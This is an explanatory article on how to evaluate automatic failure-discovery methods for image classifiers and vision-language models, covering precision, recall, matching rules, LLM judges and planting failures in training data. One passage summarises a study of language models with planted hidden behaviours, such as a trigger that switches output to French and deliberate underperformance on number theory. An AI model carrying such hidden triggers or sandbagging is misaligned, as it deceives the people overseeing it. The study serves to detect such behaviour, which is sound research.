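# How to evaluate methods that automatically find a model's failures: precision, recall and coverage

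## What failure discovery methods report and what can be checked

An image recognition model can be right most of the time and still fail repeatedly on one kind of picture. A failure discovery method automatically searches for such kinds of input. It takes a trained model, usually with a set of labelled images, and reports candidate failures. Developers can use the reports to decide what new data to collect, or to avoid deploying a model where it would do badly. Evaluating a discovery method means finding out how many of its reports are true and how many failures it missed.

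Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, trained a model to name the objects in everyday photographs. The model detected broccoli in 58% of the photographs that contained it. They then ran a discovery method called PlaneSpot on the broccoli photographs, and it returned several groups of images on which the model made many errors. Three people looked at one of these groups, and all wrote that the model does worse on broccoli on pizza.

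A developer who reads that conclusion might start collecting photographs of pizza. This makes sense only if the model does worse on broccoli on pizza in general, which the returned images cannot establish. PlaneSpot ranks groups with many errors first, so these images may just be ones the model happened to get wrong. Even if the conclusion about pizza is correct, the model may also do badly on broccoli in soup, and the method may have missed that.

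The broccoli model is a classifier, a program that assigns an image labels from a fixed list. A vision-language model takes an image and a text, such as a question, and produces an answer. Many discovery methods work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for images. Similar images tend to get similar numbers, so a program can group images by how close their embeddings are. Some networks, such as CLIP, embed text in the same space, so a program can also look for the phrase nearest to a group of images.

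A slice is a set of examples that share an attribute, and an error slice is one on which the model underperforms. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. Models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to rely on the chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment. These models often make mistakes on X-rays without a drain, where a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

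### Three forms of report

PlaneSpot reports groups of existing images. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot and uses "blindspot" to mean an error slice, which is a set of images that share a recognisable concept and on which the classifier does much worse than on the rest of the data. A reported group is correct if its images come from such a slice. A high error rate within the group is weak evidence of this, because a method can select just the misclassified images from a set that the classifier mostly gets right. For example, a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people gets 10 out of 100 wrong. A method that returns exactly those 10 would wrongly suggest that the model always fails when people stand next to zebras.

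Other methods report a description in words. In this literature, a hypothesis is a description, written by a person or a program, of a group on which the model is said to underperform. Domino first forms groups of images, then picks a phrase for each group whose embedding lies close to that group. PRIME (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2023) starts with the words instead. A tagging program labels every image with words such as "grass" or "night", and PRIME looks for combinations of tags on which accuracy drops.

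A hypothesis is correct if the model does worse on inputs that fit its wording, including inputs the method never saw. It is therefore a broader claim than a group of images, and easier to test if the words pick out something definite. Sometimes they don't. When Rezaei and colleagues ran Domino on photographs of foxes, one description it produced was "a photo of the titanic sinking". *GH-ESD* (2025), which covers tasks such as object detection, adds a statistical check. It scores how well each image matches a hypothesis and tests whether performance falls steadily as the match improves. One failure in its evaluation is a detector that mistakes red traffic signs for stop signs.

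Some methods create new test cases and report the ones the model gets wrong. Such a report is correct only if each input is sound and the model's answer to it is wrong. A small edit to an image can change whether a statement about it is true, and a paraphrase can change a question's meaning, so a model that changes its answer may be behaving properly. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) therefore treats a changed output only as a candidate failure and uses an automated judge to check whether the original answer still holds. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the candidates. Human labels agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the confirmed failures, so some error remains after the check.

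Generated images carry a similar risk, because they may not show what the prompt described. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) tests classifiers on pictures from a text-to-image model. When the prompt described a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest, one classifier labelled 25% of the pictures as snowplows. If the image generator had drawn snowplows, the classifier would have been right and the reported failure false. A second classifier labelled only 1% of the same pictures as snowplows, which is decent evidence that they do show minivans.

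Genuine failing inputs establish a failure mode only once someone has said what kind of input they represent and shown that the model does worse on that kind than it does overall. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, train one model to write questions about photographs that another model answers wrongly. They first discard invalid questions, such as those with no unambiguous answer or those that need no image. They then compute the failure discovery rate, the fraction of valid generated tests that the target model gets wrong. The rate was 66.7% with no reward for variety and 47.6% with the full reward, but the full reward raised the number of distinct skills that the questions probed from 108 to 126. The higher rate came largely from repeating a few question templates, such as "How many...", that were already known to produce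 failures.

Some methods combine these forms. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a stronger vision-language model that probes a smaller one during development and keeps a catalogue of the smaller model's weaknesses. Each cluster in the catalogue has a severity score and the probes that expose the weakness. An evaluator would need to check both the individual probes and the general claim based on them.

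### How large a gap makes a failure mode

A failure mode is a describable kind of input on which a model does clearly worse than it does overall. To give "clearly" a meaning, Johnson and colleagues define the performance gap of a model on a group:

performance gap = accuracy on a reference set − accuracy on the described group

Their reference set is all the images of the same object class. The hypothesis counts as correct if the gap exceeds a threshold, τ. Suppose τ is 20 percentage points and a model finds the broccoli in 58% of all broccoli photographs. The hypothesis that it does worse when there is also pizza counts as correct if the model finds the broccoli in fewer than 38% of the broccoli photographs with pizza.

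The number of failure modes depends heavily on τ, whose value the model does not determine. Rezaei and colleagues report the model's accuracy on ape photographs with one, two or three particular tags. The last column below shows the model's accuracy on the whole ape class, 86.23%, minus each of these accuracies.

| Tags on the photograph | Accuracy | Performance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| hang, branch, black | 41.18% | 45.05 |
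| branch, black | 54.67% | 31.56 |
| hang, black | 56.25% | 29.98 |
| hang, branch | 56.33% | 29.90 |
| branch | 69.23% | 17.00 |
| hang | 70.09% | 16.14 |
| black | 73.21% | 13.02 |

At a threshold of 10 points, all seven rows count as failure modes. At 20 points four do, at 30 points two, and at 40 points one. Two of the pairs fall short of the 30-point threshold by a tenth of a point or less, so one more mistake in each would probably be enough to reach it.

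The seven rows also overlap, since a photograph of a black ape hanging from a branch belongs to all of them. Whether the model has one problem with apes or seven depends on how finely one describes it. To limit this duplication, PRIME keeps a tag only if removing it makes the group noticeably easier for the model. Even so, on a dataset of 17 animal classes, it found 132 failure modes with a 30-point threshold and at least 30 images per group. Of these, 36 had one tag, 68 had two, 24 had three and 4 had four, so a search that stopped at single tags would have found only 36 failure modes for the same model and images.

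Finer descriptions produce much higher counts. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) looked for slices defined by three attributes at once, with accuracy at least 20 points below the model's overall accuracy. On just five kinds of bear, it found 1,086 error slices for one classifier, 499 for a second and 384 for a third. The first classifier is unlikely to have over a thousand separate problems with bears. The counts can rank the three classifiers, because the same attributes and threshold apply to all of them, but comparing them with PRIME's 132 is not very informative.

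The size of a failure also depends on the reference set. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare a slice with everything outside it, while Johnson and colleagues compare it with the whole class, including the slice. If the slice makes up a share w of the class, the gap to the whole class equals (1 − w) times the gap to the rest of the class. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a model has 41.2% accuracy on tennis rackets without people and 86.6% on tennis rackets with people, a gap of 45.4 points. If half of the photographs had no people in them, the gap to the whole class would be 22.7 points, and the failure would meet a 30-point threshold only under the first definition. An evaluation therefore has to report its threshold, its reference set and how fine-grained its descriptions are for readers to interpret its counts.

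### What an evaluator can ask

Once failure is defined, an evaluator can measure precision, the share of what a method reports that is correct. Precision can be measured over examples or over hypotheses. In one test of *GH-ESD*, the known failure was that a model outlined sliced bananas badly, and 7 of the 10 top-ranked images in the best-matching reported slice belonged to this failure, so precision over examples was 0.7. Precision over hypotheses is the share of reported descriptions that are correct. If a method returns 20 descriptions and 12 of them pass the threshold on suitable images, its precision over hypotheses is 0.6. A method can score well on one measure and badly on the other, so a precision figure is hard to interpret if the type isn't stated.

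Coherence is a separate property: how far the members of a reported group share one concept that a person can name. A random handful of misclassified images has the highest possible error rate but usually no coherence. The ten unlucky photographs of zebras with people share an easily named concept, but the obvious conclusion from them is wrong. In their user study, Johnson and colleagues found no significant association between whether a group looked coherent and whether it was confirmed.

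Precision and coherence concern only what the method returned. To learn what it missed, an evaluator needs a ground-truth list of failure modes the model is known to have. Recall is the share of that list that the method finds, while coverage is the share it finds of all the model's failure modes, known or unknown. If a method finds three of four known failure modes, its recall is 75%. If the model also has sixty unknown ones and the method finds none of them, its coverage is below 5%.

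Papers often use "coverage" for something narrower than the share of all failure modes found. Rezaei and colleagues mean the proportion of failing images that fall into some reported group. Metzen and colleagues mean how evenly their generated images spread over a set of attribute combinations fixed in advance. Jain and colleagues use "skill coverage" for the average number of skills that a question requires, which measures how complicated the questions are.

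### Why a real model has no complete list

Measuring full coverage would require a complete list of the model's failure modes, which nobody can write for a model trained on ordinary photographs. As Plumb and colleagues explain, making the list would mean checking every coherent subset of the data to see whether the model underperforms on it.

The number of subsets grows quickly as attributes and values are added. Metzen and colleagues describe cars by five colours, five backgrounds and four body types, which gives 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 combinations. If a description may also leave an attribute open, as "red car in a forest" does, there are 6 × 6 × 5 − 1 = 179. For minivans they used five attributes (viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background) with more values each, which gives 18,720 full combinations. They tested 1,230 of them, about 7%, chosen so that every combination of values for any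 three attributes appeared at least once. They generated 16 images per combination, 19,680 in total. The full set would have required almost 300,000.

Chen and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of possible slices. For n attributes with at most m values each, the bound is the sum, for i from 1 to n, of (n choose i) × mⁱ, which equals (m + 1)ⁿ − 1. Three attributes with five values each allow 215 slices, and ten such attributes allow more than 60 million.

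Computing power is only part of the difficulty, because a search can find only the failures that its tags describe. PRIME uses about 100 tags per class, which allow roughly 4 million combinations of up to four tags, and it searches 17 classes in under five minutes, partly by skipping combinations that few images show. But it drops rare tags before it starts, so it can miss failures on unusual kinds of images. The tagging program also misses tags. In a check on 100 butterfly photographs, it found about 82% of those that applied. Some failures may have no suitable tag at all. Metzen and colleagues point out that images can share a geometric layout that is difficult to put into words. Other failures concern subgroups so rare that the dataset contains too few examples to measure accuracy.

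Evaluators of real models therefore work with partial lists of failures. Recall on the listed failures is still well defined, but false reports are much harder to count. As Eyuboglu and colleagues note, a trained model may also underperform on coherent slices that nobody labelled. A reported group that matches nothing on the list might therefore be a mistake or a real failure that the evaluator did not know about.

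## Matching reports to a known list and scoring them

An evaluator with a list of known failures has to decide which reports match which entries before counting anything. A method rarely returns the exact images or words on the list, so evaluators with different matching rules can score the same output very differently.

Suppose a classifier has two planted failures, which are failures that the evaluator deliberately put into it. Failure A contains 100 test images and failure B contains 50 others. A discovery method returns three groups that share no images:

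| Group | Images | In A | In B | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 50 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 45 | 0 | 27 | 18 |

Groups 1 and 2 both look like A, and group 3 looks like a noisy version of B. Whether the method counts as having found both failures depends on which score is used.

### Precision and recall of a group

Group precision is the share of a reported group that belongs to a given failure:

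group precision = images in both the group and the failure ÷ images in the group

Groups 1 and 2 have a precision of 0.9 for A (36/40 and 45/50), and group 3 has a precision of 0.6 for B (27/45). Group precision doesn't measure how much of the failure the group leaves out. A group of ten images, all from A, would have a precision of 1 even though it misses the other 90 images in A.

Group recall divides the same overlap by the size of the failure:

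group recall = images in both the group and the failure ÷ images in the failure

Group 1 has a recall of 0.36 for A, group 2 has 0.45 for A, and group 3 has 0.54 for B. Group recall doesn't depend on what else is in the group, so a group containing the whole test set would have a recall of 1 for both failures.

Plumb and colleagues therefore set thresholds for both precision and recall. They count a group as belonging to a failure if its precision reaches λp, and a failure as covered if recall reaches λr. They used 0.8 for both on synthetic images. With a high precision threshold, a person who looks through a group sees few unrelated images. A weaker rule would only require a group to do better than chance, but for an uncommon failure such a group can still be mostly unrelated images. In an earlier evaluation they cite, as few as one in seven images in a group came from the true failure.

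The recall threshold guards against conclusions that are too narrow. In one of Domino's published examples, the failure was "people wearing glasses" but the returned images showed men wearing glasses. Plumb and colleagues note that a user could wrongly conclude from such images that the model has a gender bias.

### Discovery rate and false discovery rate

No single group contains even half of A, but groups 1 and 2 together contain 81 of its 100 images. Plumb and colleagues give credit for this by computing recall over the union of all groups that belong to the failure:

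union recall = images of the failure that lie in at least one group belonging to it ÷ images in the failure

With λp at 0.8, the union recall of A is 0.81. The union recall of B is 0, because group 3 isn't precise enough to belong to B.

The argument for using the union is that a user can combine the groups they see. In one of Plumb and colleagues' examples, a model does badly on images of ties without people, and some of these images show cats wearing ties. The model represents the images with cats separately from the others, so a method is likely to return them as a separate group. A user who sees both groups can still work out the general problem.

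The score doesn't account for how many groups have to be combined. If a method returned 20 groups of five images, each with four images from A, the union recall would be 0.8 and A would count as covered, though probably few people would recognise the 20 small groups as one failure.

The discovery rate and the false discovery rate then summarise the whole output:

discovery rate = failures whose union recall reaches λr ÷ failures on the list

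false discovery rate = groups that belong to no failure on the list ÷ groups reported

With both thresholds at 0.8, A is the only failure found, so the discovery rate is 1/2. Group 3 belongs to no failure, so the false discovery rate is 1/3. With both thresholds at 0.5, group 3 belongs to B and covers 54% of it, so the discovery rate is 1 and the false discovery rate is 0. The method's output is the same in both cases. The last column below shows the discovery rate if a single group had to cover a failure.

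| λp | λr | Discovery rate | False discovery rate | Discovery rate without combining groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | not defined | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1/2 (A) | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1/2 (A) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 (B) |

In the bottom row, A is the missed failure because groups cannot be combined, even though the method returned 81% of A and only 54% of B. The result at 0.8 also depends on a small margin. A has one image to spare, so the discovery rate would be 0 if groups 1 and 2 had each contained one fewer image from A.

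The discovery rate weights every failure on the list equally, whatever its size or severity. It also doesn't penalize false reports, so it should be reported alongside the false discovery rate.

Calculating the false discovery rate requires a complete list of the model's failures. Suppose the classifier also has a failure C that the evaluator doesn't know about, and that 40 of the 45 images in group 3 belong to it. (An image can belong to both B and C.) Group 3 is then a true discovery with a precision of 0.89, but at a threshold of 0.8 the evaluator would count it as false. For this reason, Plumb and colleagues report no false discovery rate for their tests on real photographs.

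Two details of their calculation can lower the figure. First, they count only the top-ranked groups a method needs to reach its discovery rate, because they let methods return more groups than necessary. If the method ranks the groups in the order 1, 2, 3, it reaches its discovery rate of 1/2 after group 2, and the false discovery rate at 0.8 is 0 instead of 1/3. Second, they leave out models for which the discovery rate is zero. A method that finds everything in one model and returns ten worthless groups for another would have an average false discovery rate of 0.

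### Scoring only the top of each group

A more common score looks at just the first few images in each group. Many methods rank images by how strongly they belong to the group, and Eyuboglu and colleagues measure how many of the top k come from the true failure. They use k = 10 and take the best-matching group for each failure:

precision-at-k = the highest value, over all reported groups, of (top-k images in the failure ÷ k)

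An evaluator then averages this over the failures on the list. Suppose the top ten images in groups 1 and 2 all come from A, and the top ten in group 3 all come from B. Precision-at-10 is 1 for both failures, so the method has a perfect score. The score would still be perfect if the method had never returned group 2, even though 64 of A's 100 images would then be missing from its results. Group 3 also has 18 images, out of 45, that have nothing to do with B, and these don't lower the score.

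The gap can be much larger with real lists. In the evaluation of *GH-ESD*, the stop-sign failure has 2,449 listed instances, but GH-ESD's perfect score of 1.0 on it is based on ten of them, or about 0.4%.

Precision-at-10 also ignores how many groups a method returns, and taking the best match favours methods that return many. If a failure makes up 10% of the images and a method ranks images at random, a single top-ten list has about a 1 in 600 chance of containing five or more images from the failure. With 102 independent lists, the chance that at least one does is about 15%, and with 3,666 it is over 99%. These are the numbers of slices that GH-ESD and its competitor HiBug2 returned in GH-ESD's main evaluation. HiBug2 still had the lower precision-at-10, so this advantage doesn't explain GH-ESD's lead, but it could easily mislead in a closer comparison.

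Eyuboglu and colleagues formally define success by the precision of a whole group instead. A method succeeds if, for every true slice, at least one group has a precision above a threshold β. In the example, the method succeeds if β is 0.5 and fails if β is 0.8. Recall and extra groups don't affect the result, and a method that finds only A gets no partial credit.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, combine precision-at-10 with a score that looks at the whole of the matched group. They use precision-at-10 to choose one group for each failure, then compute:

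matched-group frequency = images in both the failure and its matched group ÷ images in the matched group

They average this over the failures as well. In the example, A's match is group 1 or group 2, both with a frequency of 0.9, and B's match is group 3, with 0.6, so the average is 0.75. Despite its name, this is the group precision of the best match and doesn't measure how much of the failure the method found. If the method cut group 1 down to its top ten images and A matched that group, the average would rise to 0.8, while the group's share of A would fall from 36% to 10%.

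Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the score may favour many small groups, but argue that a broad failure can hide several narrower ones. A model that does badly on blond men might have problems with young men and with men with rosy cheeks, and a developer could fix each separately. They contrast their score with completeness, which is highest when all the images of a known failure land in one group and could hide such differences. This is a reasonable argument for wanting pure groups, but not for leaving out recall. Union recall would measure how much of a failure the groups contain without penalising a method for splitting it.

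CB-SLICE forms groups only from images that the model got wrong, so its recall depends on how the known failure is defined. One of its tests uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where landbirds on water are a known failure. The model classified about 80% of these landbirds correctly. If the failure includes all of them, a method that returns only errors can't get a recall above about 0.2, and would miss the failure even at a threshold of 0.5. The same method could reach 1 if the failure includes only the misclassified ones.

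### Splitting, merging and granularity

GH-ESD's evaluation relies mainly on precision-at-k because failures can be described at different levels of detail. A reported slice may contain part of a listed failure or parts of several, so slices and failures often don't match one to one. Recall then depends on the matching rule. In the worked example, the recall of A is 0.81 if the evaluator combines groups, 0.45 if only the best group counts, and 0 if a group needs a precision of 0.95 to count.

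Merging causes the opposite problem from splitting. Suppose the method had returned a single group containing all 150 images from the planted failures A and B, and no others. Its precision would be 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B, so the method would have found neither failure with both thresholds at 0.8, and only A with both at 0.5.

To find out why a method missed a failure, Plumb and colleagues sort that failure's images into four categories. Some images are in no group, and some are in groups that belong to the failure but cover too little of it. Others are in merged groups, which pass the precision threshold only if all planted failures count as one. The rest are in impure groups, which contain too many images from outside any planted failure. A merged group still shows the user real failures, even though the false discovery rate counts it as a false report. Merging accounted for a large part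 of the misses by all four methods they tested.

Sometimes the list itself is arbitrary, as in this weather version of an abstract example from Plumb and colleagues. Suppose a test set has 25 photographs for each combination of day or night and rain or no rain, and a model fails on every photograph taken at night or in rain. One evaluator might list the failures as "night" and "rain by day", while a method might report "rain" and "dry nights". Both descriptions cover the same 75 photographs, so neither is more correct.

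With both thresholds at 0.8, the method's discovery rate is still 0. "Dry nights" belongs to "night" but covers only half of it, and "rain" is half night and half day, so "rain" belongs to neither failure. Lowering both thresholds to 0.5 makes "rain" belong to both failures and raises the discovery rate to 1.

To prevent this, Plumb and colleagues require any two planted failures to have different values for at least two of the same attributes, as "rainy nights" and "dry days" do. People who document an existing model's failures can't choose them to be unambiguous, so they would have to look for equally good alternative lists and accept those too.

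### Matching descriptions to the list

When a method reports descriptions, an evaluator can compare words instead of images, most simply by looking for the name of the failure. Domino ranks thousands of phrases for each group, and Eyuboglu and colleagues check whether the name of the true slice, or a synonym from the dictionary database WordNet, appears among the top k words. For rare slices, the success rate was 34.7% with k = 1 and 57.4% with k = 10, so the result depends heavily on k.

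This rule takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it rejects correct paraphrases. One failure on GH-ESD's list is that a detector misses faces that aren't vertical, and the best-matching report was "faces with extreme head tilt", which a name search would probably reject. The rule can also accept a report that has the right word but the wrong meaning. If the failure is that a model misses closed umbrellas, a report containing the word "umbrella" doesn't show that the method identified the problem.

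A person can recognise paraphrases and tell an open umbrella from a closed one. But people differ in how strict they are, and someone who knows which method produced a description may judge it more leniently. Judging HiBug2's 3,666 descriptions at half a minute each would also take one person about 30 hours, and an evaluator would want several people to judge each one.

Many evaluators therefore use a language model as the judge. In *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023), GPT-4 scores a description 0 for no match with the true answer, 0.5 for a partial match and 1 for a perfect match. On 200 descriptions, its scores correlated at 0.80 with the average of four human annotators' scores. This is fairly good, but a judge that is consistently too generous could have the same correlation, because correlation only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together.

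*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) compared a judge with one person on 100 pairs of predictions, asking which prediction in each pair was closer to its expected label. The judge and the person agreed exactly on 64 pairs and made opposite choices on 3. In the other 33, the person often saw a tie where the judge saw a small difference. Judges like this are probably more reliable for detecting large differences between methods than small ones.

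A more worrying problem is that a judge can score one method more generously than another. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied language models with planted behaviours, such as switching to French when a hidden trigger appeared. They used methods that make a model describe its own behaviour, and a judge decided whether each description matched the planted one. They sampled several answers to each of 100 questions, and one match was enough for a hit.

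One method, Split Personality Training, got 44 hits out of 100. When Kutsyk and Zieliński read the matching reports, they found vague statements that the model behaves differently on different topics. They then required a report to contain "French" or "France". Split Personality Training's hits fell to 0, while those of their own method fell only from 90 to 85. The judge had understated the difference between the methods because Split Personality Training wrote long, vague reports that were easy to accept.

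The instructions to the judge affect this too. Kutsyk and Zieliński's prompt tells the judge to accept a report of doing badly on maths problems when the planted behaviour is deliberately doing badly on number theory problems. When the planted behaviour is giving very long answers, the judge should accept "issues with response length" but reject "I sometimes communicate poorly". By the same standard, "misses faces" might count as a match for "misses blurry faces". An evaluator who wants to know what data to collect would need a stricter rule.

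Allowing several attempts makes a false match more likely. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of descriptions and a method gets five independent attempts, the chance of at least one false match is about 23%. As a baseline, Kutsyk and Zieliński also measured how often a model's reports matched without any special reporting method.

### Precision and recall over hypotheses

GH-ESD's evaluation uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count correct hypotheses. The judge sees one reported hypothesis and a numbered list of the true failures. It answers with the number of the matching failure, or with −1 if none is a good match. The scores are:

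hypothesis precision = hypotheses that match some failure on the list ÷ hypotheses reported

hypothesis recall = failures on the list that at least one hypothesis matches ÷ failures on the list

GH-ESD had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.90 on a list of 21 detection failures. This means roughly 75 hypotheses matched about 19 failures, so many of the hypotheses must repeat one another, which neither score penalises. The judge can match each hypothesis to only one failure, so a hypothesis that covers two gets credit for one.

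The matching rule is also less clear than the formulas make it look. In the main text of GH-ESD, a slice counts as a match if it is "semantically related" to a true one, which a broad description could easily satisfy. The prompt in the supplement is stricter and requires the same objects, context, conditions and actions. For HiBug2, the paper describes the criterion as loose. Anyone repeating the evaluation would need to use the exact prompt to get comparable numbers.

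The matching rule can change the scores a lot. Suppose failure A is "bicycles at night" and B is "bicycles lying on the ground", and the method describes its three groups as "bicycles on dark streets", "bicycles under street lamps" and "bicycles in long grass". A search for the exact names finds no matches, so precision and recall are both 0. If a judge accepts the first two descriptions as matches for A, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1/2. If a very lenient judge accepts all three, both scores are 1. Unlike union recall, this procedure never combines descriptions, so if two descriptions amount to a listed failure only when taken together, neither counts as a match.

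A report's wording can also match the list even if the method found nothing in the model. Another language model could guess that object detectors struggle with blurry or partly hidden objects, and some of its guesses would match. An evaluator can measure how well guessing alone does by collecting guesses from a language model that has no access to the tested model or its errors, then scoring them in the same way.

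A group's description can also fail to match its images. For the failure "person in the car missed", GH-ESD's best group had a precision-at-10 of 0.9, but its description was "out of focus person". The best group also scored 0.9 for planes whose outlines the model drew too large when something was in front of them, but its description was "airplanes with custom paint jobs". A developer who read only the descriptions would collect the wrong photographs.

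Partial credit can make a text score less abrupt, but evaluators must then choose how to count partial matches. *MOOSE-Chem2* (2025) evaluates proposed chemistry hypotheses by splitting the true hypothesis into components and rating how well the proposal recovers each one, from 0 to 3. "Soft recall" counts every component rated above 0. "Hard recall" adds up the ratings and divides by the highest possible total. The best method had a soft recall of 40.4% and a hard recall of 23.0% for the same proposals. The three methods tested ranked in the same order under both scores.

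*DiscoveryBench* (2024) also splits hypotheses into parts. It matches parts that apply in the same context, computes an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for the contexts, and then compares the variables. For a vision model, the parts could be the object, the condition and the type of error. The report "Red octagonal object near stop sign" would get credit for the object but not for the error, since it doesn't mention that the detector mistakes one sign for another.

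### Choices to make before seeing the results

An evaluator should write down these choices before running any method, because many of them can change a score. The first choices concern the list: how detailed its entries are, which alternative descriptions are equally good, and whether a failure includes the images the model gets right.

The number of reports needs a limit too. Plumb and colleagues limited every method to ten groups and tuned each method's settings on 20 separate test cases. Konforti and colleagues set the number for most of the competing methods with a formula that rewards compact, well-separated clusters, and used the number HiBug2 produced. Either approach can be defensible, but if methods return different numbers of groups, a score that takes the best match or favours small groups is harder to interpret.

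Evaluators should ideally fix thresholds in advance, then also report results at several other values. This takes little extra work and shows whether one method is better at every threshold or only at a favorable one. Plumb and colleagues lowered both of their thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5 for real photographs because discovery is harder there, so a given discovery rate on photographs reflects a looser standard than the same rate on synthetic images. The evaluator should also decide whether groups may be combined, how to treat duplicates, and how to handle models for which a method finds nothing.

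When reports are written descriptions, the plan should include the judge's exact prompt and version, the number of attempts, and any rules for partial credit. People should check a sample of the judge's decisions without knowing which method wrote each description. The sample needs to include accepted and rejected reports from every method, because an error rate averaged across methods could hide a bias towards one of them.

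## Planting failures by altering the training data

An evaluator needs a list of known failures to measure recall, and the most direct way to get one is to create the failures. Evaluators usually do this by altering a classifier's training data so that the classifier does badly on a chosen kind of image. They then run a discovery method on the classifier and check whether the method reports that kind of image.

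### The steps

1. Choose an attribute that the dataset already labels, such as whether a photograph of an animal also shows a person. The labels identify every image in the planned failure.
2. Alter the training data. The evaluator can remove most images with the attribute, give them wrong labels, or make the attribute coincide with the correct answer.
3. Train a classifier on the altered data.
4. Confirm that the classifier does clearly worse on the chosen group, using correctly labelled images that it didn't train on.
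5. Run the discovery method on such images without giving it the attribute labels.
6. Compare the reported groups with the planted one, using a matching rule fixed in advance.

In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) planted failures in a classifier that sorts X-rays into five age groups by bone development. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one age group and left the test X-rays alone. A classifier can then learn to look for the mark instead of the bones, and if it does, it fails on test X-rays from that age group because they have no mark. Their discovery method, InfEmbed, found the failure for all three marks. This was a fairly easy test because the failure was an entire class, so a table of accuracy by class would also have shown it.

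It's important to confirm that the trained model has the planted failure, because a classifier may learn the right answers despite the altered data. If it does, a method that doesn't report the failure is correct, but the evaluator would count this as a miss.

The comparison should stay within one class. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which covers medical images, compares error rates with and without an attribute among images that have the same correct label. Otherwise, errors caused by a difficult class can be blamed on the attribute. If a classifier makes more errors on cats than on dogs, and most indoor photographs show cats, its error rate will be higher indoors even if the setting has no effect.

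The group also has to be large enough. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time on every kind of image. On a group of 20 test images, it will score 70% or lower about 20% of the time by chance, compared with about 1% of the time on a group of 100. An evaluator who tries many attributes and keeps every group with a 10-point gap will therefore count some chance gaps as failures.

### The Domino framework

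Eyuboglu and colleagues built a large test of this kind alongside their discovery method, Domino. Earlier evaluations had relied on visual inspection, purely synthetic data or a small number of slices.

They started from datasets with many labels. ImageNet sorts photographs into a hierarchy of classes, and CelebA records 40 attributes, such as hair colour, for each of more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities' faces. They also used chest X-rays and electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. For each test they chose a class to predict and an attribute, then altered the data in one of three ways:

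- **Rare slices:** they made a subclass scarce, at 1% to 10% of its class. The classifier sees few examples of it, and can do well in training without learning them.
- **Noisy-label slices:** they gave images in a subclass the wrong label with a probability of 1% to 30%.
- **Correlation slices:** they made an attribute coincide with the correct answer, with a correlation coefficient between 0.2 and 0.8.

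Suppose an evaluator wants to create a correlation slice for the task of detecting a collapsed lung. Half of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and half show a chest drain. With no correlation, each of the four combinations has 250 X-rays. To reach a correlation of 0.8, the evaluator samples 450 X-rays with both, 450 with neither, 50 with only a collapsed lung and 50 with only a drain. A classifier can now get 90% right just by looking for drains. The slice consists of the 100 X-rays on which this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

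Eyuboglu and colleagues call each combination of a dataset, a classifier and labelled slices a setting. A setting was valid only if the classifier's accuracy on the slice was more than 10 percentage points below its accuracy on everything else. This left 1,235 settings with trained classifiers:

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
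| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

Correlation slices make up 57% of the settings and natural images 80%, so an average over all settings is weak evidence of how well a method works on rare slices or medical data.

### Trained and simulated classifiers

To limit the problem of unlisted real failures, Eyuboglu and colleagues added 1,603 settings with simulated classifiers. A program draws each prediction at random, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the true label and on whether the input belongs to the slice. They set this chance to 40% inside the slice. Outside it, they used 75% for natural images and 80% for X-rays and EEG recordings. Errors outside the slice follow no pattern, so there is probably no other failure to find.

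Simulated classifiers have no internal representation, the list of numbers that a trained classifier computes for an image just before its answer. So they can't be used to test methods that rely on it, such as PlaneSpot. Their failures are also easier to find, because the gap of 35 or 40 points is much larger than the 10 points required of a trained classifier. Methods often scored higher on simulated classifiers, which Eyuboglu and colleagues attribute to the larger gaps and the absence of unlabelled failures.

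### Domino's results

Domino identified 36% of the slices in the 1,235 settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Some of its misses may be cases where it reported a real failure that nobody had labelled.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also tested which embeddings work best. Domino uses embeddings from networks trained on images (or EEG recordings) paired with text, such as CLIP. The table shows precision-at-10 for simulated classifiers:

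| Data | Embedding trained with text | Best embedding trained without text |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.570 | about 0.48 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.765 | 0.695 |
| EEG recordings | 0.697 | 0.532 |

The EEG result is less certain than the other two, because it comes from just 30 settings and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

With real classifiers, training with text no longer helped on natural images, where CLIP did no better than BiT, a network trained on images alone. Both beat the tested classifier's own representation by nearly 15 points. That gap was much smaller on correlation slices, probably because a classifier that relies on an attribute also has to represent it.

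In another experiment, Eyuboglu and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed and compared different ways of forming groups. On rare and noisy-label slices in natural images, Domino had a precision-at-10 of 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method, George.

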